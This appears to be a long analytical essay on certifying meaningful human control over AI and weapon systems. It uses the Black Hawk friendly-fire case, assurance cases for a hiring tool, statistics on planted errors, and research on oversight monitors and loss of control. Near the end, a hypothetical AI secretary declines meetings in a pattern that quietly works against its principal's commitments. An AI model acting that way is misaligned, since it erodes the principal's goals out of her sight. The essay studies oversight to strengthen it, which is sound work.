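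An assessor who inspected the operation the day before would have found working radios, decorated pilots, cautious rules of engagement and an officer with the authority to stop an attack. A careful inspection would also have found some faults. The AWACS team had done one simulator session instead of the required two, and the photographs used to teach F-15 pilots to recognise Army helicopters showed them from the ground. She could have found the gap in the radio instructions by comparing the standing order with the Black Hawks' equipment. She could not have learned from any document that controllers did not hand over helicopters or that the instructors might be asleep. The case therefore supports the view that control arises in use more strongly where practice had drifted than where the plans were already defective on paper.

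### Control spread through an organisation

Even routine military attacks usually involve many people. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who has studied how armed forces select and attack targets, argued in 2019 that the debate on autonomous weapons relies on an unrealistic picture of one operator facing one machine. NATO describes targeting as a cycle of six phases. Commanders set objectives, staff identify possible targets and match them to weapons, a commander decides what to attack and assigns forces, crews plan and fly the mission, and analysts assess the result. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the target, and relies on colleagues who chose it, identified the building and estimated the harm to civilians.

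An assessor who examined only the cockpit would conclude that this pilot lacks meaningful control, although she is flying an ordinary aircraft with a weapon that armies have used for decades. On Ekelhof's account, the control is real but distributed across the organisation. The assessor should therefore examine the whole organisation, but may not find control there either. The Black Hawk operation also distributed control among many people, but surveillance staff on the AWACS believed that they were responsible only for aircraft south of the no-fly zone, while other controllers believed that surveillance would identify unknown aircraft anywhere. If nobody in the chain understands enough to answer for the attack, distributing control produces the responsibility gap that the tracing condition is meant to exclude.

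Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who study the politics of autonomous weapons, found a different weakness in air defence, where crews have worked with automated targeting for decades. In 2021 they surveyed 28 air defence systems and several accidents. They argued that automation had left operators with few but difficult tasks: monitoring a machine that tracks and classifies objects faster than they can, then judging within moments whether it is right. A human still approves the attack, but the approval has become much less meaningful. They argued that an operator needs to understand the situation, how the system selects targets and where it is weak, and needs a real chance to question the system's output.

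In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet. McCarthy's MIT thesis, *A system theoretic safety analysis of friendly fire prevention*, which Leveson supervised, applies Leveson's model of accidents to this case and treats it as a failure of a whole control structure.

Bode and Watts also argue that practice creates norms. Each time an army fields a system in which the operator does a little less, and nobody objects, people come to regard that degree of control as acceptable. If a standards committee based its pass mark on ordinary practice, it would write the reduced level of control into the standard, and every system that met it would receive a valid certificate. Better testing would not solve this problem. Their evidence is limited because they worked from public sources, and armies reveal little about how crews behave on uneventful days.

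Ilse Verdiesen, who researched autonomous weapons at Delft, begins with the possibility that nobody can recall such a weapon after launch. Control in the engineer's sense, the capacity to cause or prevent an outcome directly, may therefore be gone by the time harm occurs. Her framework for comprehensive human oversight covers control before, during and after a weapon's use, at three levels. The technical level concerns the machine's behaviour, the socio-technical level concerns its operators and how they work with it, and the governance level consists of institutions that can inspect what happened, question those involved and require changes. Verdiesen considers the governance level the most important for oversight and says accounts of meaningful human control tend to leave it out.

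She borrows an analysis of responsibility from the political philosopher Robert Goodin, in which being responsible for something means seeing to it that it happens. Its merely happening is not enough. The responsible person must satisfy herself that some process will bring it about and check from time to time that the process still works. By this standard, an employer who obtained a certificate for the hiring tool and never checked the tool again would not be seeing to it that people control the hiring, even if people did control it by luck.

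### Oversight on paper

Research on civilian AI has reached a similar position. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity, often distributed across people and organisations, and assess it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three layers, using the example of a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report. In systemic oversight, staff monitor the model's performance across many patients and have it retrained if it declines. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties, for example by demanding retraining after reports from patients.

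The layers depend on one another. A radiologist who corrects the same error every day but has no channel for reporting it protects only her own patients. Gaube and colleagues also describe how organisations undermine overseers, for example with productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of the machine's output. Relying on AI can also weaken the expertise people need to oversee it. A reviewer who was competent when she passed the course may be less competent after two years of agreeing with the tool.

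Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call the worst outcome "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer is formally in place but has too little time, evidence, expertise or authority to judge independently. A record of her approval is then poor evidence that anyone could have stopped the decision. The article is a perspective piece that describes how oversight can fail but does not estimate how often it fails this way.

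Kasneci and Kasneci add that approval figures are ambiguous. If reviewers accept nearly every output unchanged, the model may be very good or the review may be a formality, and an inspector cannot tell which from the log. She could find out by planting errors, like the wrong scores mixed in to test the hiring managers, but that means testing the reviewers at work.

### What a regulator could require

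The view that control exists only in use is meant to expose ineffective safeguards, but it could also excuse people from providing any. If control exists only in use, it seems that nobody can show it in advance, and a regulator has nothing to require. Employers required by law to "achieve control in practice" would not know whether they complied until something went wrong and an investigator arrived. A manufacturer that sells one system to five hundred hospitals could say that control is a matter for each ward, which would shift responsibility from the company that designed the system to the nurses who use it.

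Defenders reply that although control arises in use, many of the conditions for it exist beforehand, and a regulator can demand those. In *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) maintain that people's ability to control a system depends strongly on the design of the system and of the organisation around it. They add that engineers can build and test the control loops that connect people to machines. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues likewise write of designing for emergence, and a property can be emergent and still be testable.

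The official response to the shootdown supports this reply. According to GAO, the US Defense Department and the Air Force took hundreds of corrective actions, including adding Black Hawk flight times to the daily orders that all crews received. The Army also fitted the helicopters with new radios, the Air Force changed its aircraft recognition training, and an F-15 pilot joined the task force's staff. A regulator could have required any of these changes in writing beforehand, and an inspector could have checked them.

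For AI systems, Kasneci and Kasneci propose conditions that an organisation can meet and an outsider can verify:

- a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions;
- access for reviewers to the primary evidence, as well as the model's output;
- defined ways to override a decision or refer it upwards;
- a named person responsible for the safety of the whole deployed system;
- failure thresholds at which the organisation must stop or withdraw the system.

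Gaube and colleagues offer a template for organisations to record who monitors what, how often, with what authority, and whom they tell. When they applied it to a hiring system, writing down the roles and decision thresholds revealed a risk that two officially appointed overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. The exercise exposed on paper the sort of fault in a relationship between people that is supposed to appear only in use.

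The reply shows that regulators would have something to require. But it gives up the strongest version of the view, because it allows that an assessor can learn a good deal about control before anyone uses the system. The remaining claim is that the required conditions make control possible but do not constitute it. For example, the second hiring firm could raise its review time to twenty minutes per candidate, and its reviewers could still spend nearly all of that time answering email.

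Drift adds a requirement for continued auditing. Operation Provide Comfort already had a reporting rule, a command officer aboard the AWACS, a minimum amount of simulator training and instructors to supervise new crews, but it had no formal audit to show commanders how far these had lapsed. A regulator who takes the shootdown seriously would therefore require somebody to compare the work with the written procedure, and to keep doing so after approval. Leveson herself presents SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, as a success, and it does issue certificates. It certifies a boat initially and then requires the Navy to maintain that certification, with audits, for as long as the boat is in service.

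## The case for a limited certificate renewed on evidence from operation

An assessor could treat human control the way the US Navy treats submarine safety. She would certify a narrow claim about one group of people working with one machine in one setting. She would state the claim's assumptions, give the certificate an expiry date, and decide in advance which findings would lead her to renew or withdraw it.

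On this view, the maker of the hiring tool cannot obtain a certificate of human control, because it sells only the tool. The firm that gives its reviewers twenty minutes for each candidate might obtain one for those reviewers, while the firm that gives them one minute with the same software probably would not. Similarly, an airline pilot holds a rating for one type of aircraft and must pass regular checks to keep it.

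A NATO workshop on meaningful human control called for certifying human-machine teams, and a later report by a NATO research group gives a reason to do so. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, the group sees control as part of a complex system of people and technology that needs attention throughout its life, rather than as a simple attribute. The group lists 17 methods, including design guidelines, measures of situation awareness and training for whole organisations, and says that no universal solution exists. An assessor who used several of these methods would still need a way to reach a decision from the results.

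### Writing an assurance case

Safety engineers do this with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Rushby (2007), in *Just-in-Time Certification*, describes every certification as a judgement based on claims, evidence and an argument connecting the two. Under many older standards, developers follow prescribed procedures and hand over prescribed evidence, while the claims and the argument stay largely implicit. Rushby mentions a study of aircraft software that shows the problem with this. The most critical software had gone through more demanding tests than software one level below, but nobody had to explain in writing what risk the extra tests reduced. Automated analysis found anomalies at about the same rate at both levels.

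Someone writing an assurance case starts with a claim precise enough that it could turn out to be false. She divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support, and explains why the smaller claims together establish the main one. She then lists her assumptions, which the argument needs but nobody has shown to be true. A short case for the more careful of the two hiring firms might run as follows.

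| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | From 1 April to 30 September, the six named reviewers for customer-service jobs, using version 4 of the tool, correct at least nine in ten wrong scores before the candidate hears the result. The head of recruitment understands the tool well enough to answer for its use. |
| Definition | A score is wrong if two senior managers, working separately from the firm's written job requirements, both place the candidate on the other side of the pass mark. |
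| Argument | Reviewers will correct wrong scores if they can recognise them, have the time and authority to change them, and do so under ordinary working conditions. |
| Evidence of recognition | In March the assessor planted 80 wrong scores among ordinary files, and the reviewers corrected 78. |
| Evidence of time and authority | The rota allows twenty minutes a file. In a trial, each reviewer changed a score, and the software held back the candidate's letter until she had finished. |
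| Evidence of understanding | In an interview, the head of recruitment explained how she chose the pass mark and which candidates it tends to exclude. |
| Assumptions | The tool's real mistakes resemble the planted ones. The reviewers could not tell which files were tests. Nobody reviews more than 20 files a day. |
| Grounds for withdrawal | A software update, a change of reviewers or targets, or more than three misses in the next 80 planted errors. |

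The reviewers missed 2.5% of the planted errors, but their true miss rate could be higher. With 95% confidence, it is below about 8%, which is within the 10% that the claim allows.

The assumption that real mistakes resemble planted ones is the easiest to challenge. If the assessor planted crude errors, such as a score of 5 out of 100 for a fluent and experienced candidate, the reviewers could catch nearly all of them and still miss a tool that takes a few points off everyone with a regional accent. A critic can identify this weakness by reading the case, and the assessor can respond by planting subtler errors.

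Additional evidence does not always increase confidence. Suppose the assessor also asks a manager to watch the reviewers for a day, and the manager finds their decisions sound. The manager's observation and the planted errors both depend on the firm's written job requirements, so if those are wrong, both will mislead the assessor in the same direction. Rushby warns against assuming that different kinds of evidence fail independently, and recommends statistical models that represent how they depend on one another.

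### Permission that can grow or shrink

The grounds for withdrawal make the hiring certificate provisional. In *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024) propose a whole system of regulation based on that principle, called dynamic certification. A regulator first approves a system for limited use under strict constraints, then widens the approval as evidence accumulates, and narrows or revokes it if performance declines or new risks appear. For example, a drone might begin with daytime flights over countryside and later receive permission to fly at night or over towns. The approach is modelled on medicine, where regulators usually approve a new drug for a narrow use first.

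The proposal has three stages of testing, which Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrate with a robot that delivers parcels in a city. Early-stage testing uses formal models and simulators, and can reveal conflicts between requirements, such as delivering quickly and moving slowly through crowds. Transitional testing takes place in a controlled part of the real world, for example a secluded section of a city, where testers create situations in which the robot is likely to fail. In confirmatory testing, the robot works on ordinary streets under close monitoring.

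At the hiring firm, early-stage testing could use old applications for which the managers have already agreed on the correct scores. For transitional testing, the assessor could plant the most misleading errors she can devise at the end of a shift or in the busiest week of the year. Confirmatory testing would cover live hiring for one type of job.

Dynamic certification does not by itself protect human control. Bakirtzis and colleagues expect a system that proves reliable to earn more autonomy, including the right to make higher-level decisions "with less human oversight". A firm that did this with its hiring tool might end up with no human reviewers, even though its certificate was well supported. To certify human control, the assessor has to widen or narrow the system's permissions based on how well both the people and the machine perform.

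*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this because it tests an AI agent together with the people who check its work. Its framework, READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), comes from the company Scale AI. In the case study, the agent completes a task and states its confidence. An oversight policy accepts the answer if that confidence is above a threshold and otherwise sends it to a person. READY uses one set of cases to find the cheapest policy that reaches a chosen reliability, freezes that policy, and tests it on fresh cases. The policy qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on its reliability, not just the measured average, meets the target. The resulting deployment profile gives the policy, its reliability, the amount of human review, the cost and the assumptions.

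The case study covered 16 AI systems and 750 audits of medical records. One kind of audit checked whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Equally accurate systems can need different amounts of review, because one may be better at flagging its doubtful answers.

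The reliability of the whole arrangement, R, follows from the share of cases the policy accepts without review (c), the accuracy on those cases (a), and the success rate of the people who review the rest (h).

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Suppose a policy accepts 60% of cases, of which 80% are right. These contribute 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. To reach 0.76 overall, the reviewed cases must contribute the other 0.28, so reviewers must get 0.28 ÷ 0.4, or 70%, of them right. READY can use the same calculation, with an allowance for sampling error, to find the lowest reviewer success rate at which a policy would still qualify. Chatrath and colleagues say that in the medical study they assumed this rate rather than measuring it, and they attach no statistical confidence to it. They also note that the policy sends people a selected group of cases, which may be unusually difficult, so reviewers' performance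 on ordinary cases is a poor guide to h.

A deployment profile is a good model for a limited certificate because it contains a figure that evidence from operation can confirm or refute. But showing that a system is reliable doesn't show that people control it. If the agent reached the reliability target alone, the most efficient policy would involve no people.

Software can check some of a certificate's assumptions continuously, as a car's camera checks that the driver is watching the road. Rushby suggested doing parts of certification while a system runs. Engineers could generate a monitor that blocks any action that breaks a safety protocol, where they might normally prove in advance that a component always follows it. Checking while the system runs is easier in one respect, because the engineers need to consider only the configuration in place, not every one that might arise.

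At the hiring firm, a monitor could release a rejection letter only if the tool is still version 4, the reviewer is one of the six, she has opened the recording, and she has handled no more than 20 files that day. The assessor would then not have to trust the firm to respect those limits. Rushby restricts the idea to automated calculations and excludes human judgements, so the monitor, like the camera, cannot check the reviewer's understanding.

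### What the records can show

Organisations that want to renew a certificate have to collect the evidence while the system is in use. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and measure the same 94% accuracy. One introduced the model in a randomised order that allows comparison with earlier care, logs every time a clinician overrides it, and keeps records that an outsider can check. The other let clinicians use it as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. Only the first hospital can defend its decision to keep using the model.

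Override rates are easy to collect, but they share the ambiguity that Kasneci and Kasneci found in approval figures. The table describes three invented firms whose logs would look alike, because each reviewed 1,000 files and changed 20 scores.

| | Wrong scores from the tool | Wrong scores corrected | Right scores changed | Wrong scores missed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, careful reviewers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
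| Poor tool, inattentive reviewers | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 | 2% |
| Good tool, reviewers who change scores at random | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 2% |

If e is the tool's error rate, s the share of errors that reviewers correct, and f the share of correct scores they change by mistake, the override rate is e × s + (1 − e) × f. Observing the override rate alone is therefore not enough to determine e, s and f.

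The assessor can measure s directly with planted errors, because she knows where they are. Missed real errors are harder to find because they go unlogged. They are especially hard to find in hiring, because the firm never learns how a rejected candidate would have done the job, and a candidate who never sees her score has little reason to complain about it. Complaints and incidents alone would therefore mostly reveal people the firm should not have hired.

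The remedy is to have managers re-check a random sample of the scores that reviewers approved, without seeing the tool's score. Suppose reviewers handle 15,000 files, correct 225 wrong scores and approve the other 14,775. Managers re-check 1,000 of the approved files and find five wrong scores. That suggests that about 74 of all the approved scores are wrong, and that the reviewers missed about a quarter of the tool's mistakes. Those missed mistakes would not appear in the override log, which contains only the 225 corrections.

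Response times are mainly useful as evidence that control is missing. A reviewer who approves a twenty-minute interview after forty seconds has not watched it, but one who takes twenty-five minutes may have watched it or may have been doing something else.

An investigator may also want to know whether a person could have stopped a particular decision. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) sets out what a record must contain for an investigator to answer such a question from it. The record needs a typing, which links each recorded event to the relevant legal category, and the relation between events on which the answer depends. For human intervention, it must show who had authority to intervene at the moment of decision and whether that person had a usable period in which to do so.

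Suppose the logs at two firms both contain the line "14:02, score 41, approved by reviewer 7". At one firm, the software sends the rejection letter the next morning, so the reviewer could have stopped it. At the other, the software had already sent the letter at 14:01. Because the line is the same in both logs, it can't show whether the reviewer could have stopped the letter. Making the log tamper-proof, or recording a thousand more lines of the same kind, would not help.

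Janssen claims only that these features are necessary. A record with them can still be incomplete, selective or false. Janssen also limits the criterion to yes-or-no findings about particular events, so it does not apply to how often reviewers miss errors in general. The logical point holds, but its practical importance depends on how many organisations keep records that lack these features. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three expert panels would try to answer the same questions from increasingly rich records, but has not reported results.

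### How many errors a claim needs

The number of errors that reviewers must catch follows from a short calculation. Suppose they miss wrong scores at a true rate p, and each miss is independent of the others. The chance that they catch n errors in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a perfect run leaves plausible, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If all n errors are caught, an assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n.

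To show a miss rate below 1%, reviewers must catch 300 errors without missing any. If the tool is wrong in 2% of cases, they must review about 15,000 files to encounter that many errors. At twenty minutes per file, this takes 5,000 hours, or about three years for one reviewer. Somebody must also re-check the files that the reviewers approved to confirm that they missed nothing. If the supplier improves the tool so that it errs in only 0.2% of cases, the firm needs 150,000 files, because reviewers encounter errors less often.

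Even good reviewers will often fail a test this strict. If their true miss rate is 0.5%, half of what the claim allows, they have only a 22% chance of catching 300 errors in a row. If they miss one, they need about 475 errors in all to support the same claim. Showing a miss rate below 10% takes only 29 errors caught in a row, or 80 errors with no more than three misses. The hiring firm therefore claims in its assurance case that reviewers catch nine in ten errors, not 99 in 100.

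The same rule applies to random re-checks. If managers re-check 100 approved files and find no errors, the true error rate among approved files could still be nearly 3%. With 14,775 approved files, that would mean up to about 440 missed errors, nearly twice as many as the reviewers caught.

The calculation also requires independent trials, and errors that the same person reviews are not independent. Chatrath and colleagues therefore require the statistics to match the claim. If the claim concerns only the six named reviewers, the assessor can count the errors each of them catches. If it concerns everyone who passes the firm's training course, she has a sample of six people, however many files they read. Even if all six do well, nearly 40% of people trained this way could still do badly. Limiting the certificate to the named reviewers makes it less useful to the firm but much easier to support.

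Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result for computers. They considered an observer who begins with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for a time t₀ without failure. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

With no other evidence, a program that has run without failure for any given time, say 1,000 hours, has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. Some aircraft systems must have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. An observer would need to watch such a system run without one for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to have even a 50% chance of seeing it last another billion. Only strong, well-founded prior evidence could shorten the wait.

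By this formula, Operation Provide Comfort's three years without an accident would on their own have justified no more than an even chance of another three without one. Even that estimate was too optimistic, because the formula assumes a constant failure rate and working practice was drifting.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They still considered its basic message valid but denied having set any fixed numerical limit. What testing can show depends on the claim, the confidence required and the evidence available for a particular system. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, and the doubts are then about other things, such as whether the process for judging outputs can be trusted. In the hiring firm, the two senior managers decide which outputs are correct. Fast computers also help the firm less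 than they help a software company, because the firm can run a million simulated interviews through the tool overnight but not through a reviewer.

### Updates, new staff and second attempts

After any change to the arrangement, some of the old evidence may no longer count. Littlewood and Strigini argue that after fixing a fault, engineers can be confident that the program is no worse than before only if they run it for a long time again without trouble, because a bad fix can do unlimited damage. They add that a program's reliability at one site does not transfer to another. Chatrath and colleagues apply a similar rule to oversight policies, requiring anyone who changes a policy after seeing the test results to test it again on fresh cases.

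If the hiring firm reviews 1,000 files a month and the supplier updates the tool every three months, reviewers see 3,000 files from each version, containing about 60 errors. Catching all 60 supports a claim that reviewers miss fewer than 5% of errors. The firm could never support a claim of 1% from real errors, because that would take 300 of them and each update resets the count to zero.

An assessor may be able to reuse earlier evidence after an update by running the old and new versions on the same stored interviews and comparing the scores. If the scores are identical, the reviewers' record still applies. If the new version gives different scores to 200 candidates, she can look at what those candidates have in common and plant new errors of that kind. A retrained tool might make fewer obvious mistakes and more plausible ones, which would make the reviewers' work harder even though the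 tool had improved.

The supplier might argue instead that its past updates caused no trouble. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a similar case, in which a development method has succeeded in all n of its past uses. With no prior knowledge of the method, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight harmless updates, that is 90%, so the next update might still have a one in ten chance of causing trouble. The formula also applies only if the next update resembles the earlier ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between pieces of software.

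A new reviewer has no record, so if one of the six leaves, the assessor can keep the certificate for the other five and add the newcomer once she has caught 29 planted errors in a row. But practice can also drift while the reviewers stay the same. No single event will alert the assessor to this, so the certificate needs an expiry date as well as a list of grounds for withdrawal.

Renewal also gives weak reviewers more chances to pass by luck. Reviewers whose true miss rate is 10% have about a 5% chance of catching all 29 errors in a test. If their firm repeats the test every month until they pass, they have a 44% chance of doing so within a year. The assessor should therefore record every attempt and demand a longer run after each failure. Srivastava and Sah likewise want organisations to decide how much confidence a decision requires before they look at the evidence, and to require more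 when mistakes would do more harm. They leave open how to calculate that confidence.

### Learning at other people's expense

Certifying on evidence from operation is morally troubling because people can be harmed while the evidence is collected. In the example of the 15,000 files, about 74 people received a wrong score that no reviewer corrected, and some of them may have lost a job so that the firm could get its data. They had not agreed to take part in an experiment. The EU AI Act's duties to monitor systems after sale raise the same concern, since monitoring detects harm to people who are already exposed. Bakirtzis and colleagues share this concern and call "deploy and monitor" a recipe for repeated failures. Their stages are partly meant to test a system before it goes into operation.

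One reply is shadow use, in which the managers decide on candidates as before for three months while the reviewers separately check the tool's scores and nobody acts on the result. No candidate suffers from the tool's mistakes, and the firm can compare the two sets of decisions. But the firm pays for the work twice, and the reviewers may work differently when they know that nothing depends on their decisions.

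Staged release limits how many people a failure can reach, but it also limits the evidence. In the first 500 files, the tool makes about ten mistakes. If reviewers catch all ten, their true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. The firm can protect these first candidates by having a manager re-check every file before any letter goes out, then re-check only a sample as evidence accumulates. The tool saves no work during the first stage, so a firm under pressure to cut costs will want to end this stage early.

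Planted errors put nobody at risk if the software restores the true score before anyone acts on a test file. Reviewers can work through 80 of them in about 27 hours, far less time than it would take for 80 real errors to turn up. Laboratory and simulator studies can supply similar evidence before the tool is introduced. But the assessor can plant only the kinds of mistake that she has thought of. She must also plant them sparingly, because frequent errors could reveal the test, and reviewers who find a mistake in every fifth file may stay more alert than those who find one in fifty.

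Some risk remains after all of this, because the first person affected by an unforeseen kind of mistake will be a real applicant. Littlewood and Strigini describe a regulator's choices when testing cannot support the claim that safety requires. The regulator can keep the system out of use, allow it with limited confidence, or set a lower requirement for the early years and openly treat that as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. Littlewood and Strigini object to stretching the technical evidence to avoid that decision.

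The choice is easier where people can undo the harm. The hiring firm can offer an interview to a candidate it rejected by mistake, which makes a period of learning easier to defend. An air-defence crew has no such remedy, and it learns more slowly. If it approved ten real attacks a year, it would need thirty years to reach 300 cases, even if the machine were wrong every time. Its certificate would have to rest almost entirely on exercises.

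## Whether necessary conditions add up to a sufficient one

An inspection or exercise can show that something human control requires is present. An assessor can certify control itself on this basis only if she has checked everything it requires and found enough of each, and if the things she checked separately also work together.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call their four properties "necessary from a design perspective" but not sufficient for meaningful human control. They argue that designers and regulators cannot account in advance for every interaction between people, machines and institutions. They therefore recommend "designing for emergence", which means arranging the social, physical and technical surroundings so that control is likely to develop in use. A certifier then has to decide whether likely control is enough to certify a system.

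### Refusing and granting

The absence of any one required property is a conclusive reason to refuse a certificate. But an assessor who finds all four properties has only ruled out four reasons to refuse, and she still needs a reason to grant the certificate.

Refusing certification is harder in practice than in theory. On the Delft account, only the complete absence of a property rules out control, which an assessor will seldom find. She is more likely to find a log that omits changes made after six o'clock, or a head of recruitment who can explain the pass mark but not the training data. To refuse certification on such findings, she needs a minimum for each property, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues leave those minimums to a close study of each setting.

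Defenders of certification from parts can reply that passing the checks is still evidence of control. Every firm with control will pass a sound check for something control requires, and some firms without control will fail it, so control is more common among the firms that pass than among all the firms checked. The table shows this for three invented groups of 100 firms.

| Firms with control | Firms without control that fail the checks | Firms that pass | Share of passing firms that have control |
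|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 of 60 | 70 | 57% |
| 40 | 54 of 60 | 46 | 87% |
| 10 | 81 of 90 | 19 | 53% |

Passing demanding checks can therefore make control probable, but the last two rows show that the probability after the same checks is much lower where few firms have control to begin with. Replacing the invented figures with real ones would require a method other than the checklist for determining which firms in a sample have control.

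### Two errors or twelve

Suppose the hiring tool gives a wrong score in 2% of cases and, in a trial, the reviewers catch 90% of the wrong scores. Of 1,000 candidates, 20 receive a wrong score and the reviewers correct 18, leaving 2 uncorrected. The assessor passes the tool on its error rate and the reviewers on their detection rate.

In the trial, each reviewer handled 20 files a day and spent twenty minutes on each. But the tool scores an interview in seconds, so the firm invites many more people to apply, and each reviewer soon has 150 files to review in the same hours. That leaves less than three minutes per file, and the reviewers now catch only 40% of errors. They correct 8 of the 20 wrong scores and miss 12, six times as many as the checks implied. The tool still errs in 2% of cases, and the reviewers would still catch 90% of errors if they had twenty minutes per file. Both parts passed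 their checks fairly, and the failure occurred because the tool's speed left reviewers less time for each file.

These figures are invented, but the mechanism is familiar. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists time pressure among the factors that can undermine an overseer's knowledge of a case and, at the extreme, their power to intervene.

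Improving one part can also make the whole worse. Suppose the supplier halves the tool's error rate to 1%, and the firm takes this as a reason to keep reviews under three minutes. Of 1,000 candidates, 10 receive a wrong score, and the reviewers catch 4 and miss 6. That is three times as many missed errors as in the trial, when the tool's error rate was twice as high.

The same can happen with the four properties, although Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect that more of any one will bring more control. A firm might strengthen the link between decisions and responsible people by requiring reviewers to write a report whenever they change a score. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must justify each override may stop overriding when they doubt they can explain themselves well. The firm would then have better records, but its reviewers would correct fewer mistakes. *Reframing AI Loss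 of Control* (2026), a paper on what being in control requires, cites the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's more general "control paradox", in which more control in some areas tends to go with less in others.

Some failures between parts are easy to find. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from a gate that stops the rejected action. At the hiring firm, the override might work and the log might record each change, while the program that sends letters still reads the original scores. An assessor could discover this in ten minutes by changing a score and waiting for the letter. Defenders of certification can therefore treat every connection as one more part to check. But the list grows quickly, because ten parts have 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three. And the effect of workload on attention appears only when the assessor tests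 the connection at the right volume.

### The missing premise

To conclude from her two findings that 2 errors per 1,000 will get through, the assessor must also assume that reviewers will detect errors at least as well in operation as they did in the trial. This is the operator assumption in assume-guarantee reasoning, and it is a factual claim. Before the tool goes live, she can make it plausible by running the trial at 150 files a day. Afterwards, she can plant errors and measure how often reviewers detect them. In ISO's vocabulary, she can validate the assumption in advance but cannot verify it, because it is about work that nobody has done yet.

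The premise is easier to monitor if it states the minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. If the firm can accept 5 wrong scores per 1,000, its reviewers must catch at least 15 of the 20 errors, or 75%. Chatrath and colleagues calculate the equivalent figure for their medical audits. Assuming that reviewers would resolve 90% of the cases sent to them, they found that 15 of the 16 AI systems met the reliability target. They then calculated how far reviewer success could fall before each system missed the target. The limit was 66.1% for GPT-5.5 and 89.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna, so GPT-5.6-Luna would have missed the target if reviewers had been only slightly worse than assumed.

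The result depends heavily on the assumption. Their figures imply that 12 systems would still qualify under the same policies if reviewers resolved 80% of cases, but only five would at 75%. None would qualify if reviewer success fell to 40%, as detection did at the hiring firm.

GLM-5.2 failed for a different reason. It sent only 10.9% of its cases to human reviewers, so even perfect reviewers could not have brought the whole system up to the target with the required confidence.

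Certification also depends on two questions that measurement cannot settle. The first is how many wrong scores are acceptable. The employer might tolerate 5 in 1,000 and the five candidates might not, so someone with the authority to decide must set the limit. The second is whether the list of requirements is complete. An assessor can find an omission, but no number of successful checks can prove that there are none.

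Researchers also propose different lists. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, parts whose goals serve the goals of the whole, and "requisite variety", meaning enough different responses to match the disturbances the environment can produce. The paper warns against treating this list as complete, and points out that no real system has enough responses for every possible disturbance. By this list, the hiring firm has a weakness that the four properties do not single out. Its reviewers can change a score, but they can do little about a tool that misjudges a whole class of applicants.

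### What a system would do and what a person understands

One could try to avoid an open-ended list by going back to tracking and tracing. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts the two conditions to scientific research and treats them as sufficient for meaningful human control when both hold for some of the people involved. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe each condition only as necessary, and do not let one make up for the other. They write that systems nobody properly understands and endorses are outside human control "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive they may be" (quoted in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, 2025, a paper on AI-assisted ethics research).

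Even if the two conditions together are sufficient, an assessor still has to establish them. Tracking is harder to establish because it concerns what the system would do if people's reasons were different. To test this, the firm could, for example, tell everyone that patience with customers now matters more than speed, and the assessor could check whether the scores and the reviewers' decisions shift accordingly. But each test covers one change in one set of circumstances. If ten considerations can each be present or absent in an application, there are 1,024 combinations, and reviewing one file of each kind would take about 340 hours.

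She could skip most combinations if each consideration always counted the same way. But Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, adopt as a working assumption the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's view that the same fact can be a reason to do something on one occasion and a reason not to do it on the next. A candidate who criticises her last employer may seem difficult to work with, but the same criticism may count in her favour if she is describing a safety breach that she reported. Testing how the system treats criticism in general would not show whether it can tell the two cases apart.

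A test of single decisions can also miss a pattern across many of them. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI secretary that manages correspondence for the head of a research group. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a full slot. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals fall on them. The head of the group considers supervising students one of her main duties and would object if she saw the pattern. An assessor who checked the decisions one at a time would pass them all. The secretary responded to the reasons that bear directly on each meeting but not to the broader commitments behind them. Drawing on work by Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, Baum and colleagues call these proximal and distal reasons.

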